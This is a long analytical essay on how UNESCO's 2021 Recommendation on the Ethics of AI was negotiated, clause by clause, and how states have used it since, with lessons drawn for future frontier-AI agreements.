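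So Russia got one caveat that covers the whole text, and the others used it to resist caveats in individual clauses. The trade made sense for both sides, because Russia could disregard any clause it disliked and governments that wanted to follow the text got clearer instructions. But it was possible only because the general caveat is so permissive. Negotiators who want frontier AI commitments that states can later be held to could not offer such a caveat, and they should expect harder bargaining over each clause.

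### The states that were absent

Only 102 member states had delegates at the formal drafting sessions, so 91 of the 193 adopting states, nearly half, were absent. Even fewer joined the informal talks, where delegates did most of the detailed work. Some of the absent governments may have sent written comments, but only 48 states commented, so at least 43 neither attended the formal sessions nor commented. The true number is probably much closer to 91, because a government that cares enough to comment will usually also attend. Natorski similarly finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant efforts in AI diplomacy.

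The absent states probably went along because the text was not binding and other governments had already settled it. Its wording may have mattered to them somewhat, since they could have read the finished draft and objected in November. But they were not there to ask for a clause to be reworded, so bargaining over words explains little about why they accepted the text.

The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time and attended only as an observer, without a vote. The country with the most leading AI developers therefore never had to decide whether it could accept the text.

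The figure of 193 is the size of UNESCO's membership. The General Conference adopted the recommendation by acclamation, without counting votes. Under UNESCO's rules, only the President of the General Conference and the Director-General sign a recommendation, although *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes this one as "signed by 193 countries".

### How much is left for ambiguity to explain?

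When she presented the agreement, Audrey Azoulay recalled that many people had thought it would be "extremely hard if not impossible" to find common ground among the 193 states, Global Issues reported. Natorski, who studied governments' written positions and records of the debates, describes some member states as having liberal preferences and others "sovereignist" ones, which put national control first. Natorski attributes the compromise to the text's hybrid structure, which accommodated both camps, and to its ambiguous wording, which helped to settle particular disputes.

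The rapporteur's report supports this only in part. Geingos describes around 25 disputes, depending on how one counts them. In roughly half, delegates kept the existing text, and the objecting government gave way, missed a deadline or had its concern recorded. Delegates clearly loosened or broadened the wording in only about five. In the others, they mostly added a reference, moved some text or agreed on a list.

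This count probably understates the role of ambiguity. The report omits most of the 300 amendments, and it would be less likely to record a dispute that delegates resolved with an ambiguous phrase than one that ended with a government asking to have its objection noted. Delegates also kept undefined terms from the original text. In April, GPD asked governments to remove terms such as "quality of life" and "just" societies, and in August it found both still there. Delegates may have accepted the experts' wording because it was already ambiguous enough.

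However, UNESCO's procedure can also produce agreement on subjects other than AI. The 2019 session that requested the AI text also requested a recommendation on open science, and the 2021 session adopted both, according to UNESCO (2021). The comparison is weak because open science is less contentious, but it suggests that adopting a global recommendation in two years was not extraordinary for UNESCO.

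The low legal stakes also allowed some fairly clear language. The text opposes using AI for mass surveillance, yet Global Issues pointed out that UNESCO's members included countries known to use it this way. A government can deny that its own programme is mass surveillance, but it would have had a much stronger reason to fight the clause if a court could have tested that denial.

UNESCO would therefore probably have adopted some recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 even with much less ambiguity, because adoption needed only a majority and the text would bind no state. Ambiguity more plausibly broadened support. With clearer wording, more governments might have recorded concerns, or the majority might have had to drop some of the most disputed subjects.

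## Which words were blurred, and which became sharper?

Between September 2020 and June 2021, the draft recommendation became less clear in some places and stricter in others. Delegates settled a few disputes with phrases that support two readings, as advocates of ambiguous wording would predict. More often, they weakened a clear clause, deleted it, or kept it despite an objection.

### Natorski's explanation

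Natorski's 2024 article contrasts liberal and sovereignist governments, and his later chapter describes the main divide as being over the role of states. Many governments wanted states to keep their exclusive powers and international collaboration to be limited, while others saw a need for universal cooperation. Natorski associates the first position with Russia, Iran and some other countries, and the second mostly with Western ones.

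Natorski calls the hybrid structure behind the compromise "structural normative hybridity" and the ambiguous wording "situated normative ambiguity". He builds on the work of Luc Boltanski, a French sociologist who studied how people in a dispute justify themselves to each other, and he calls the resulting agreements fragile. In a 2023 preprint, he described hybridity and ambiguity as "mechanisms", but in the published article he calls them compromises, which is a slightly weaker claim about what caused the agreement.

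If he is right, some clauses in the drafts should set rival norms side by side, and governments should defend the balance between them. Some disputes should also end when delegates find a phrase that each side can read in its own way. We can partly check both predictions against UNESCO's own documents.

### The two drafts compared

The best starting point for comparison is the September 2020 draft, which UNESCO's experts finished before governments sent written comments. Delegates approved the final wording on 25 June 2021, in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The General Conference seems to have made only small editorial changes to it. For example, a preamble paragraph that began "Recalling" begins "Also recalling" in UNESCO's edition of the adopted text.

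| Subject (paragraph) | September 2020 | June 2021 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds of discrimination (13, 19) | Names sexual orientation and gender identity | Omits both and ends with "any other grounds" | Ambiguous wording |
| What AI is (2) | "technological systems" | "systems" | Ambiguous wording |
| Ethics and law (preamble) | "harmonizing AI-related legal norms" | "developing AI-related norms" | Ambiguous wording |
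| Military use (2) | "weaponization" | "dual use" | Ambiguous wording |
| How states apply the text (preamble) | "apply" | "apply on a voluntary basis" | Caveat |
| Decisions by algorithm (38) | People have a right to know | People "should be fully informed" | Weaker duty |
| Duty to respect the text (135) | "must respect" | "should respect" | Weaker duty |
| Monitoring (131) | Comparative index of states' policies | No index | Deletion |
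| Social scoring and mass surveillance (26) | Less explicit | AI "should not be used" for either | Stricter |
| Irreversible decisions (26) | Less explicit | A human makes the final decision | Stricter |
| Testing (51) | Less explicit | Before release to the market | Stricter |
| Safety standards (64) | "measurable, testable levels of safety" | The same | None |

### Who changed the words?

UNESCO's staff made some of these changes before the April session, when they worked governments' written comments into the draft presented there in UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021). Only phrases that delegates introduced during the talks can have ended disputes there, although the staff may have prevented some disputes by choosing softer words in advance.

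UNESCO's report on the talks helps to date some of the changes, because the rapporteur quotes the disputed words. Delegates objected to "harmonizing AI-related legal norms", and in June they changed "barriers of rights to information" to "barriers to access to information", so both original phrases must have survived the staff's revision. The delegates themselves also agreed on the new list of discrimination grounds.

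Comparing only the first and last drafts would miss a dispute over the term "constitutional practice". In September 2020, the preamble asked states to act in conformity with their "constitutional practice", but by June 2021 the text before delegates said "constitutions". Some governments pointed out that not every country has a written constitution, and the meeting went back to "constitutional practice", the term in UNESCO's own rules. Poland and Morocco recorded a concern because they thought a constitution and constitutional practice were different things.

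Other changes are harder to trace. The rapporteur mentions no argument about "weaponization" or social scoring. The change from "must" to "should" in paragraph 135 happened either in the staff's revision or in the June plenary, because the April session stopped at about paragraph 25 and the informal talks at paragraph 134. The report on the talks does not link the loss of the comparative index to any particular government.

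### Phrases that each side could read its own way

The recommendation's list of discrimination grounds is probably its best example of ambiguous wording. The list names race, gender, age, religion, disability and several other grounds, then ends with "any other grounds". A government that protects gay and transgender people can read that ending as covering them, while one that punishes homosexuality can say it covers only grounds that everyone recognizes. Nobody put a concern about the list on record, but the text lost an explicit protection for gay and transgender people.

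Delegates settled their dispute over the nature of AI in a similar way. Some saw AI systems as technological, and others as "socio-technological", a broader idea that includes the people and institutions around the machine. They deleted the adjective, which broadened the paragraph and let both sides keep their views. An auditor of a hiring program who takes the first view might test only the program, while one who takes the second would also examine how managers use its scores.

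In a third case, Iran recorded in a note how it read the phrase "multi-stakeholder approach" in the paragraph on data protection. It cited the Tunis Agenda, which reserves policy authority over the internet to states. Other governments could read the phrase as giving companies and civil society groups a larger say. Because Iran's note dates from the time, nobody can later claim that all the governments meant the same thing.

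These three cases fit Natorski's idea of situated ambiguity well. But they concern who deserves protection from discrimination, how to describe a technology, and who takes part in making rules. None settled a dispute about whether a government should restrain an AI developer.

The change from "weaponization" to "dual use" might be a fourth case, but the evidence is thinner. "Dual use" describes technology with both civilian and military applications. A government worried about autonomous weapons can still point to the phrase, while one that wants UNESCO to stay out of military matters can read it as referring to trade in sensitive goods. The June text also limits its scope to issues "within UNESCO's mandate", a phrase missing from the September draft, but it adds the aim of stimulating the peaceful use of AI. With no record of the argument, it is unclear whether the new wording resolved a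 disagreement or simply reflected UNESCO's remit.

### Ambiguous phrases that left somebody dissatisfied

The experts wanted ethical standards to help harmonize global AI law. Some governments replied that nobody had an international mandate to do this, and that a variety of rules might allow for improvement. A few also wanted the standards to be set "on the basis of" international law. The compromise was that ethical standards, "in full respect of international law", could help in "developing AI-related norms".

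Delegates replaced "harmonizing" with "developing" and dropped the word "legal". A government that favours common rules can still read the phrase as a step towards them, while another can read it as encouragement for each country to write its own guidelines. Russia still recorded a reservation, because it thought talk of either harmonizing or developing norms was premature.

Iran wanted the text to oppose "unilateral coercive measures", its term for sanctions by individual countries. Most delegates considered this a question of international law and security outside UNESCO's mandate. As a compromise, the delegates added the words "including through multilateralism" to a preamble paragraph about global cooperation. Iran had its concern recorded and could read the phrase as a mild rebuke to countries that impose sanctions alone, while others could read it as an ordinary endorsement of working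 together.

The word "multilateralism" was added to this paragraph as a concession to Iran, although Natorski places Iran among the defenders of a sovereignist approach, as opposed to a multilateral one. Governments that take either approach can favour multilateralism if they mean different things by it.

Another compromise created an ambiguity that delegates may not have intended. Iran and others wanted an explicit reference to the right to development because of the needs of developing countries. Delegates added the word "development" to two preamble paragraphs and mentioned the UN's 1986 declaration on the right to development in a third. One of the altered paragraphs now says that addressing risks should not hamper "innovation and development". Next to "innovation", "development" looks like a reference to developing technology, so an AI company could quote the line against a safety rule.

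Delegates also chose a broad term for the languages in which people should be able to learn about AI ethics. They settled on "local languages, including indigenous languages", which they considered to include minority languages. Russia, which had often asked for weaker language, wanted the more specific term here and recorded its concern that leaving out the word "minority" might exclude some people.

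### When unclear wording caused the objection

A government will accept an ambiguous clause only if it can tolerate the risk that the other reading prevails. In at least two cases during the talks, a government disliked a clause because it was unclear.

Paragraph 39 says that where people foresee serious threats to human rights, transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". Most delegates thought it important to keep this. Singapore pointed out that the text did not specify who should receive the material, and that such a general requirement could infringe privacy and intellectual property rights and compromise cybersecurity. Singapore might have found it easier to accept a clause that named a trusted regulator than one that could mean publication. Naming the recipient would probably also make it easier to agree on sharing a frontier model's code or weights, because giving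 them to one secure institution is very different from releasing them to everyone.

Russia objected to the term "gender diversity" in paragraph 92. It suggested replacing it with "gender equality" or adding a reference to boys and men. Other governments could read "gender diversity" as having more women in AI, and the meeting had agreed to emphasize women and girls. But Russia evidently worried about a broader reading, since it noted that not all countries recognize the concept. The majority kept the term.

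The dispute about gender ended in two ways. In the discrimination list, delegates removed the specific words and left the list open-ended. In paragraph 92, they kept a phrase that Russia disliked and recorded its disagreement. The first outcome supports the ambiguity explanation, but the second mainly reflects how many delegates took each side.

### Clear words that became weaker

Ambiguity is easy to confuse with dilution. A diluted clause asks for less, but everyone may agree about what it asks for.

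Under the September draft, people had a right to know about decisions made by algorithms. Some governments preferred to keep the word "right" for rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the informal talks, delegates agreed to drop the word for access to information and for being informed about algorithmic processing, but to keep it for privacy. The new wording says that people "should be fully informed". By adding "fully", the text arguably calls for more information than before, but it no longer gives people a right to that information.

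Britain and Singapore wanted to weaken the language on privacy further. They put on record their preference for the Universal Declaration's formula, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" and so implies that some interference is acceptable. Cupać, Schopmans and Tuncer-Ebetürk observe in *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) that some debates about AI governance divide democracies sharply from autocracies. This dispute does not seem to have been one of them, since Britain, a liberal democracy, also asked for weaker language.

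The change from "must respect" to "should respect" is also a mild dilution. The June text still uses "must" in places, such as paragraph 9, where efforts to promote the recommendation's values through legislation "must comply with international law". The drafters seem to have reserved "must" for duties that states already have and used "should" for those the recommendation proposes. This distinction makes it clearer that the text is non-binding.

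Delegates also reduced the role of ethics. In the September preamble, ethical principles could "powerfully shape" policy and law by giving guidance where legal norms were unclear or did not yet exist. Some governments feared this wording would suggest that human rights law was out of date and that ethics could replace it. The chair of the expert group assured them that nobody intended this, but they insisted on putting human rights law first. In the final version, ethical principles "can help develop and implement" laws and policies, with no mention of filling gaps in the law. Guidance for those gaps would have been useful for frontier AI, where new capabilities can appear before any law deals with them.

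The preamble also lost a more political line. The experts had called for global cooperation to ensure that AI strategies and regulations were "not guided only by national and commercial interests and economic competition". In the June text, this became only a call for national AI strategies to be "guided by ethical principles". Few governments would admit to failing that test, but the original line could have embarrassed any that justified weak rules by the need to beat a competitor. There is no record of who asked for the change.

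The language on business changed in the same way. The September draft asked states to ensure that all stakeholders, including companies, assumed their responsibilities. Under the June text, states should "engage" them so that they "play their respective roles". The June text does not define those roles, so the wording became more ambiguous as well as weaker. As Natorski notes, governments used a similar phrase, "respective roles and responsibilities", in the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024.

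### The missing index

The deletion of the comparative index matters most for answerability. A public comparison of states' policies would have let outsiders see which governments were doing little, and might have put pressure on them without any legal penalty. Without the index, governments could still report their own progress but would face less direct comparison with others.

Even after this change, Russia thought the section on monitoring and evaluation was too long and premature. It argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job, and that the organisation should provide its ethical impact assessment and its assessment of countries' readiness only "upon request". Many delegates disagreed and pointed to UNESCO's existing work on standards and methods. They also noted that paragraph 49 already referred to "interested Member States", a phrase they had added in the informal talks. A senior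 UNESCO official told the meeting that the tools were meant to support governments.

Russia even wanted "Ethical Impact Assessment" written without capital letters. The capitals suggest a specific procedure that UNESCO might design and promote, whereas the lower-case phrase could mean any assessment a government chose to carry out. The June text still has the capitals in paragraph 4, so delegates kept a fairly definite tool but let each government decide whether to use it with UNESCO's help.

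A firm clause with an opt-out can be more useful than a vague clause that applies to everyone. If a government agrees to an assessment with a known method, others can check whether it followed that method. But the governments with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to be assessed.

### What became stricter?

The clause on social scoring and mass surveillance is one of the strictest in the recommendation, and Inter Press Service highlighted it when reporting the adoption. The clause has no caveat such as "where appropriate", so a government cannot easily argue that its circumstances justify an exception. A government can still argue that its system is neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, since the text defines neither term, but that argument would at least be about what the system does.

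Under the same paragraph, a human should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or difficult to reverse, or when lives are at stake. This is stricter than a general call for human oversight, but it leaves largely open how carefully the person must decide. An official who approves hundreds of an AI system's recommendations an hour might satisfy the wording while exercising almost no judgement.

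Paragraph 51 comes closest to current ideas about frontier AI safety. It recommends that systems posing potential risks to human rights be tested before they reach the market. The timing is fairly firm, because an outsider can often tell whether a test came before a release. The condition that triggers testing is much less firm, because the text leaves unclear who decides that a system poses a risk. Developers can also do the testing themselves, and no result obliges them to cancel the release. A company could run a few tests the day before a launch, ignore the results and still claim to have complied.

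Paragraph 64 kept its call for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety". Despite its firm wording, the clause sets no levels, so governments could easily accept it and argue about the numbers later, when somebody else had to write the standards. Until then the clause is vague, though it does rule out standards that nobody can test. Setting one level for every kind of AI would be difficult anyway. In an interview for Maastricht University's *AI-AI Captain*, Natorski expected any global regulation to cover particular fields, such as health or self-driving cars, with much more specific rules.

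The preamble also became more precise in a few places. The experts had wanted people to have access to "critical sources of information", which might mean either essential sources or sources that criticize the government. The June text replaced this with "independent, pluralistic, trusted sources". It also added three binding treaties to its list of human rights instruments, on refugees, discrimination at work and discrimination in education. In the sentence that made the recommendation voluntary, the June text added that states should act in conformity with "international human rights law".

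Iran also contributed a stricter detail. It wanted a clause about private companies to single out those "with extra-territorial impacts", meaning effects in other countries. Most delegates refused because the clause would then exclude all other companies, but they accepted a reference to extra-territorial impact in paragraph 38, on transparency.

These additions show that adopting a text by consensus does not necessarily weaken it at every step. They are also evidence against the claim that the recommendation needed ambiguity throughout, since governments accepted some fairly demanding sentences, though the low legal stakes may have made this easier.

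### Paragraph 65 as hybrid wording

Under paragraph 65, states should ensure that those who develop and use AI comply with international human rights law. In doing so, they should take account of cultural and social diversity, including "local customs and religious traditions", with due regard to the "precedence" of human rights. This provision combines a norm that liberal governments value with one that appeals to governments wary of outside standards.

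The recommendation only partly ranks human rights above tradition. A government cannot openly claim that a religious tradition overrides a human right, but it can argue that no right has been violated. Suppose it uses an AI filter to remove posts that insult a religion. Critics say the filter violates freedom of expression, which takes precedence over tradition. The government answers that human rights law lets states restrict expression to protect public morals, and that local traditions show what those morals are. Both sides accept that human rights come first but still disagree about the filter.

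In June, Russia and Iran asked to delete the reference to the precedence of human rights. Russia also wanted to delete "local customs and religious traditions". UNESCO's report does not give their reasons. Other delegates refused because they thought the balance between diversity and human rights was very delicate and the original text was a good compromise. The paragraph stayed as it was, with no recorded concern.

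The proposal to delete "precedence" would have made the paragraph more ambiguous. Without that word, nothing would have ranked human rights law and local customs, and a government could have claimed that it had to balance one against the other. So the majority was defending the clearer version. Russia's second deletion is harder to interpret because it would have removed the most explicit support for local traditions, which a government that only wanted more room for national differences would probably have kept.

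Paragraph 65 supports Natorski's idea of hybridity in one respect, since delegates described it as a compromise between viewpoints. But it did not satisfy the two governments with the strongest objections, which tried and failed to reopen it in the last week of the talks. The compromise seems to have kept the other governments together, and they then defeated the challenge because they outnumbered the objectors.

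Paragraph 9 contains a milder hybrid in its reference to "international law including the United Nations Charter, including Member States' human rights obligations". Iran had pressed hard for the mention of the Charter, although most delegates thought "international law" already covered it. The Charter protects the sovereign equality of states and also commits them to promoting human rights, so governments in both camps can find their own priorities in it, and the majority conceded almost nothing by adding it.

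### How much did ambiguity explain?

Ambiguity helps explain why many governments with moderate differences could support the same text. Delegates did not have to decide exactly which forms of discrimination the list covered or how much say companies should have. If they had insisted on settling every such question, they might not have finished by the end of June. The records that Natorski studied may contain many more such cases.

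Ambiguity explains much less about Russia and Iran, because it was only one of several ways to keep them from objecting formally. They lost several arguments over fairly clear wording and had their disagreement recorded, and in other cases they dropped the matter. They would probably have lost a vote too, so the word "consensus" partly hides the fact that the majority prevailed.

Natorski writes that Russia and Iran consistently tried to obstruct the talks, and their reopening of settled paragraphs in the final week fits this. But they also proposed wording that entered the text, such as Russia's "on a voluntary basis" and Iran's reference to the Charter. A government that only wanted to stop the recommendation would have had little reason to ask for such changes. It seems more likely that, at least some of the time, the two governments expected the text to pass and wanted to limit the damage.

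The difference between governments with moderate doubts and determined opponents is crucial for frontier AI. UNESCO could leave a few objectors dissatisfied because its recommendation did not depend on any one of them. An agreement to limit frontier training would depend heavily on the few countries that host the leading developers. If one of those countries recorded its disagreement and training continued there, a consensus among all the others would achieve much less.

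## What have states done with the recommendation since 2021?

Governments have mostly used the recommendation to review their own AI policies, often with help from UNESCO and money from a donor. There is much less evidence that it led any of them to restrict what companies or officials may do with AI.

### What the rules require after adoption

UNESCO's General Conference can only invite states to follow a recommendation. According to *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, an early UNESCO working document, the invitation covers legislation or any other steps a state might take.

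UNESCO's constitution imposes two duties on every member state. Under one of them, governments had until 24 November 2022 to submit the text to their competent authorities, usually the bodies that could turn it into law. In Germany, the national commission for UNESCO presented the recommendation to a committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 28 September 2022, but the committee did not have to act on it.

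Article VIII of UNESCO's constitution requires states to report on the action they have taken, at times the General Conference sets. When states adopted the recommendation, Audrey Azoulay said UNESCO would ask them to "report regularly on their progress and practices", according to Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021). States only have to report, so a government that has done nothing can comply by truthfully saying so.

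### Germany's answers

Germany submitted its first report in February 2025. The federal government and the 16 states agreed on answers to a UNESCO questionnaire, with contributions from outside experts. Germany answered yes to all of the first questions, which were about whether it had promoted the recommendation, translated it and held events about it. It had informed many ministries, and its UNESCO commission had published a German translation and held events that each drew about 30 to 140 people.

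Germany answered "Neither" when asked which of UNESCO's two assessment tools it had worked on with UNESCO, and "No" when asked whether it was interested in doing so. One tool assesses a country's readiness for AI, and the other assesses the ethical impact of AI systems. Germany's UNESCO commission had instead paid for an academic study of five of the recommendation's policy areas, by Matthias Kettemann of the University of Innsbruck. Germany also had no central AI ethics commission, though many universities and research institutes had bodies of their own.

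UNESCO's questions about law and policy make it hard to tell what the recommendation changed, because a government can answer them fully and honestly even if the recommendation caused none of its AI laws. UNESCO asks whether a country has a national AI strategy and whether its binding laws mention AI. Germany listed a strategy from 2018, updated in 2020, and the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Both answers are accurate, but the strategy predates the recommendation, and the AI Act is EU legislation.

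The clearest effect Germany reported was abroad. Its development ministry runs the FAIR Forward programme with Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. The programme's staff worked with specialists from Africa and Asia to turn the recommendation into a method for finding and reducing risks in AI projects, from design and data collection to deployment. They tested the method in six of the seven countries. Germany might have funded a method for this anyway, but without the recommendation it would probably have looked different.

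Many governments may not report on the AI recommendation at all. In the first round of reporting on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science, 77 countries submitted reports, about two fifths of UNESCO's members, according to Current Awareness Portal (2025), a Japanese library news service. More governments might report on AI because it gets more political attention than open science, but some also have more to hide.

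### What the two assessments measure

UNESCO says it launched both tools on 13 December 2022 at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, in Prague. The readiness assessment examines a country, and the ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system.

In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) described the five parts of the readiness assessment: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. The assessors collect figures such as research spending and consult AI experts and other interested groups in the country. UNESCO and the government then draw up policy recommendations. Consultants may do part of the work. UNESCO worked with the Chilean government and the firm Foresight Consultancy for a year on Chile's assessment, and *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*, by the consultancy PMCG, describes PMCG's part in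 launching Ukraine's.

Here are some of the findings that UNESCO listed:

| Country | Findings |
|---|---|
| Chile | Ministries had trouble coordinating on data, and no policy covered AI and the environment |
| Senegal | Farming and environmental models trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked badly elsewhere |
| South Africa | 15% of people had basic digital skills, against a world average of about 44% |
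| Indonesia | Research spending was 0.2% of GDP, and the country needed 9 million more technology workers by 2030 |
| Kenya | 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, against 44% in urban areas |

These findings could be very useful to a ministry, but they mostly describe what a country lacks, and hardly any concern something a government or company should stop doing. UNESCO chose the findings for a submission about science and innovation, so they may make the assessment look more focused on capacity than it is. Still, a country could improve on most of these measures by training engineers and connecting villages to the internet, which would be good for other reasons but would not restrain anyone who builds powerful AI.

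UNESCO uses the gaps it finds in an assessment to decide what help to offer a government. It has no index comparing countries, because that idea was dropped from the draft recommendation before adoption. Publication provides some scrutiny. UNESCO (2025) mentions open publication and peer review at its 2025 forum as features of the assessments that one foundation paid for. UNESCO's online observatory is also meant to host results from every participating country, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*. But governments volunteer for the assessment and help carry it out, so one with an embarrassing surveillance programme can choose not to take part.

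The ethical impact assessment, which UNESCO designed mainly for public officials who buy AI systems, comes closer to a safety check. If a city wanted software to rank applicants for public housing, for example, its officials would work through questions about who might suffer from mistakes, how the supplier tested the software, and how an applicant could appeal. If the answers were bad, the city could demand changes or cancel the purchase, but the recommendation would not oblige it to do either.

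This approach would need changes before it could work for frontier AI. A city has some power over a supplier that wants its money, and it can wait to see the product before buying. When a developer trains a frontier model for its own use, no customer can demand an assessment.

### How many countries have changed anything?

The number of countries UNESCO reports working with has grown. When it published Chile's assessment, it mentioned work with more than 50 countries. By November 2025, it was carrying out the readiness assessment in over 70, and that month it said it was helping more than 80 countries bring the principles into national law.

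A country can be included in these totals long before it has any results, so they don't measure finished assessments, let alone new laws. Ukraine's project began with a public event in Kyiv, whereas Bangladesh had a complete report by 23 November 2025, when the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published the *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Including the five countries in the table, at least six had detailed findings. The true number is almost certainly higher, since UNESCO was already preparing a synthesis of completed assessments.

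UNESCO makes a looser claim about changes in law. In a guide for lawmakers, it said the recommendation had influenced numerous national AI policies and legislative proposals, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Releases New Guide to Help Lawmakers Worldwide, Navigate AI Regulation*. Policies and proposals are much easier to produce than laws, and "influenced" could mean anything from a passing citation to a draft that UNESCO's staff helped write.

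Donors have driven much of the growth. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, funded assessments in three rounds, covering four, five and six countries. Japan's government paid for six pilots, then 12 more assessments, then another six. The European Commission is supporting work in 18 countries. Together these cover 57 countries if none is counted twice, so outside money may account for most of the 70 or so. A government that accepts a free assessment shows some interest in AI ethics but has not yet given anything up.

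### Would the same policies exist anyway?

Governments had several other reasons to write AI policies at the time. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published its own AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed a very similar list that June. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, five days before delegates first met to negotiate the UNESCO text.

Chile is probably the best evidence of UNESCO's influence. It published its first national AI policy in October 2021, a month before the General Conference adopted the recommendation. But UNESCO intended Chile's readiness assessment to inform an update of that policy. In May 2024, the government issued a revised policy and sent an AI bill to Congress.

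The year of joint work very likely influenced the revision. However, the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU's law does, and Chile had also signed up to the OECD principles. The recommendation therefore probably affected what Chile's policy covers and when the government revised it, but Chile would have had an AI policy without it.

Any influence the recommendation has will be harder to detect in Ukraine. The country has been a candidate for EU membership since June 2022 and has to bring its laws into line with the EU's. Any AI law it passes is likely to resemble the AI Act, whatever its readiness assessment finds.

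Bangladesh would be a better test because it belongs to neither the EU nor the OECD. If its government adopts an unusual measure that its readiness report proposed, UNESCO will have a strong claim to some of the credit. A general law on AI and privacy would be weaker evidence of UNESCO's influence, since Bangladesh could have copied one from many other sources.

If these cases are typical, the recommendation matters most where a government has few other models to follow and little expertise of its own. An agreement on frontier AI would have to influence countries with large AI industries, which usually have both models and expertise, as Germany's lack of interest in the assessments illustrates.

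### Social scoring and mass surveillance

Paragraph 26 of UNESCO (2022), which opposes social scoring and mass surveillance, is a harder test than an assessment because some governments would have to give up things they value to comply with it.

The best-known evidence on mass surveillance concerns Xinjiang, in western China. In August 2022, the UN human rights office published an assessment that described extensive surveillance and large-scale arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim minorities there. Much of the evidence predates the recommendation's adoption in November 2021, so it cannot show whether China changed course afterwards. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even debating the assessment.

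The office based its conclusions on international human rights law, which is understandable because a critic who can cite a binding rule has little reason to rely on a voluntary one. For the same reason, how often people cite paragraph 26 is a poor measure of its value. The paragraph could still help where a state has not joined the relevant treaty, or where the treaty was written without AI in mind.

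A Russian case shows how a binding rule can produce a clearer result. In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Police had apparently used facial recognition to track him down after he protested alone in the Moscow metro in 2019. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights by the time of the ruling, which limited its practical force, but the ruling settled what the convention required.

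Russia could have argued under paragraph 26 that finding one protester is not mass surveillance. Critics could have replied that the cameras have to scan everybody's face to find that protester. Both readings are reasonable, and UNESCO's text doesn't name a body that could choose between them.

The AI Act has a firmer rule on social scoring. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate harm, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. People can still argue about what is disproportionate, but regulators and courts can settle the question. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already included a ban on social scoring by public authorities, so UNESCO cannot take much credit for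 restraint within the EU.

People who want "red lines" for AI can also cite a 2021 report from the UN human rights office, which called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe the report as a foundational resource for such campaigns.

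UNESCO has had a procedure since 1978 for complaints about human rights in its fields, which include education, science, culture and information. Someone could perhaps use it to complain about the surveillance of journalists or academics. But the committee that hears these complaints meets in private and seeks a friendly settlement, so a government would face little public pressure.

According to Hickok and colleagues, the UN's new scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026 with evidence of human rights violations, growing harms to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. These problems might have been worse without paragraph 26, so the evidence does not prove that the paragraph had no effect. To detect an effect, researchers would need to find a government that cancelled or changed a surveillance programme and show that the recommendation played a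 part in the decision.

### Can UNESCO keep track of its members?

The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which examines how UN agencies are run, reviewed all of UNESCO as part of its 2025 work. Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*, found that UNESCO had no central system for tracking its governing bodies' decisions. This makes it harder for member states to check whether staff have carried out those decisions. The office that serves the governing bodies was critically understaffed, and many posts were vacant, particularly in the field. UNESCO had improved its evaluations but did not systematically use the findings in its planning.

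Some of the evidence is staff opinion, which Goitsemang treats as perception rather than fact. The evidence also stops at August 2025, and the AI ethics team may work better than the organisation as a whole. Even so, UNESCO would have to improve considerably before it could track what 194 governments do about 141 paragraphs.

Goitsemang also found that voluntary contributions had become central to UNESCO's operations. They have clearly helped the readiness assessments spread, but donors fund some kinds of work more readily than others. A foundation or a development ministry can easily justify paying for an assessment that a country has asked for. Few donors would pay UNESCO to investigate a member state that had not asked to be investigated, and a government under investigation could stop cooperating with UNESCO on everything else.

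### The United States joins and leaves

The United States, which had only observed the 2021 negotiations, rejoined UNESCO under President Biden in July 2023. The recommendation then applied to it as a member state.

On 22 July 2025, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again. Under UNESCO's constitution, the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, so it is still a member in early December 2026. The State Department objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes" and its admission of Palestine as a member state. Disagreement about AI therefore does not seem to have been the main reason for leaving.

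Azoulay said at the time that the American contribution was about 8% of UNESCO's total budget. Losing it will strain UNESCO's finances, but the organization has operated without American money before. For AI, it may matter more that from January 2027 the United States, which has the most leading AI developers, will have no duty to tell UNESCO what it has done about the recommendation. This removes only a weak form of accountability, since membership never obliged the United States to follow the text.

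A state can also leave an organisation that oversees a binding treaty, but it has more reason to stay if membership brings something it wants, such as access to technology or information about its rivals. UNESCO's AI work offers advice and assessments, which are valuable to a government with few experts but not to one whose companies build the leading models.

### Success for whom?

Hickok and colleagues, who all work with the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, count the recommendation among the texts that laid the foundation for AI governance based on human rights. They see growing international convergence around that approach. As evidence, they point to newer UN institutions such as the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

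The recommendation may have made these institutions easier to create. But Hickok and colleagues trace them more directly to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory body to which their organisation had submitted a plan. New institutions are also weak evidence of convergence if their member governments disagree about what the institutions should do.

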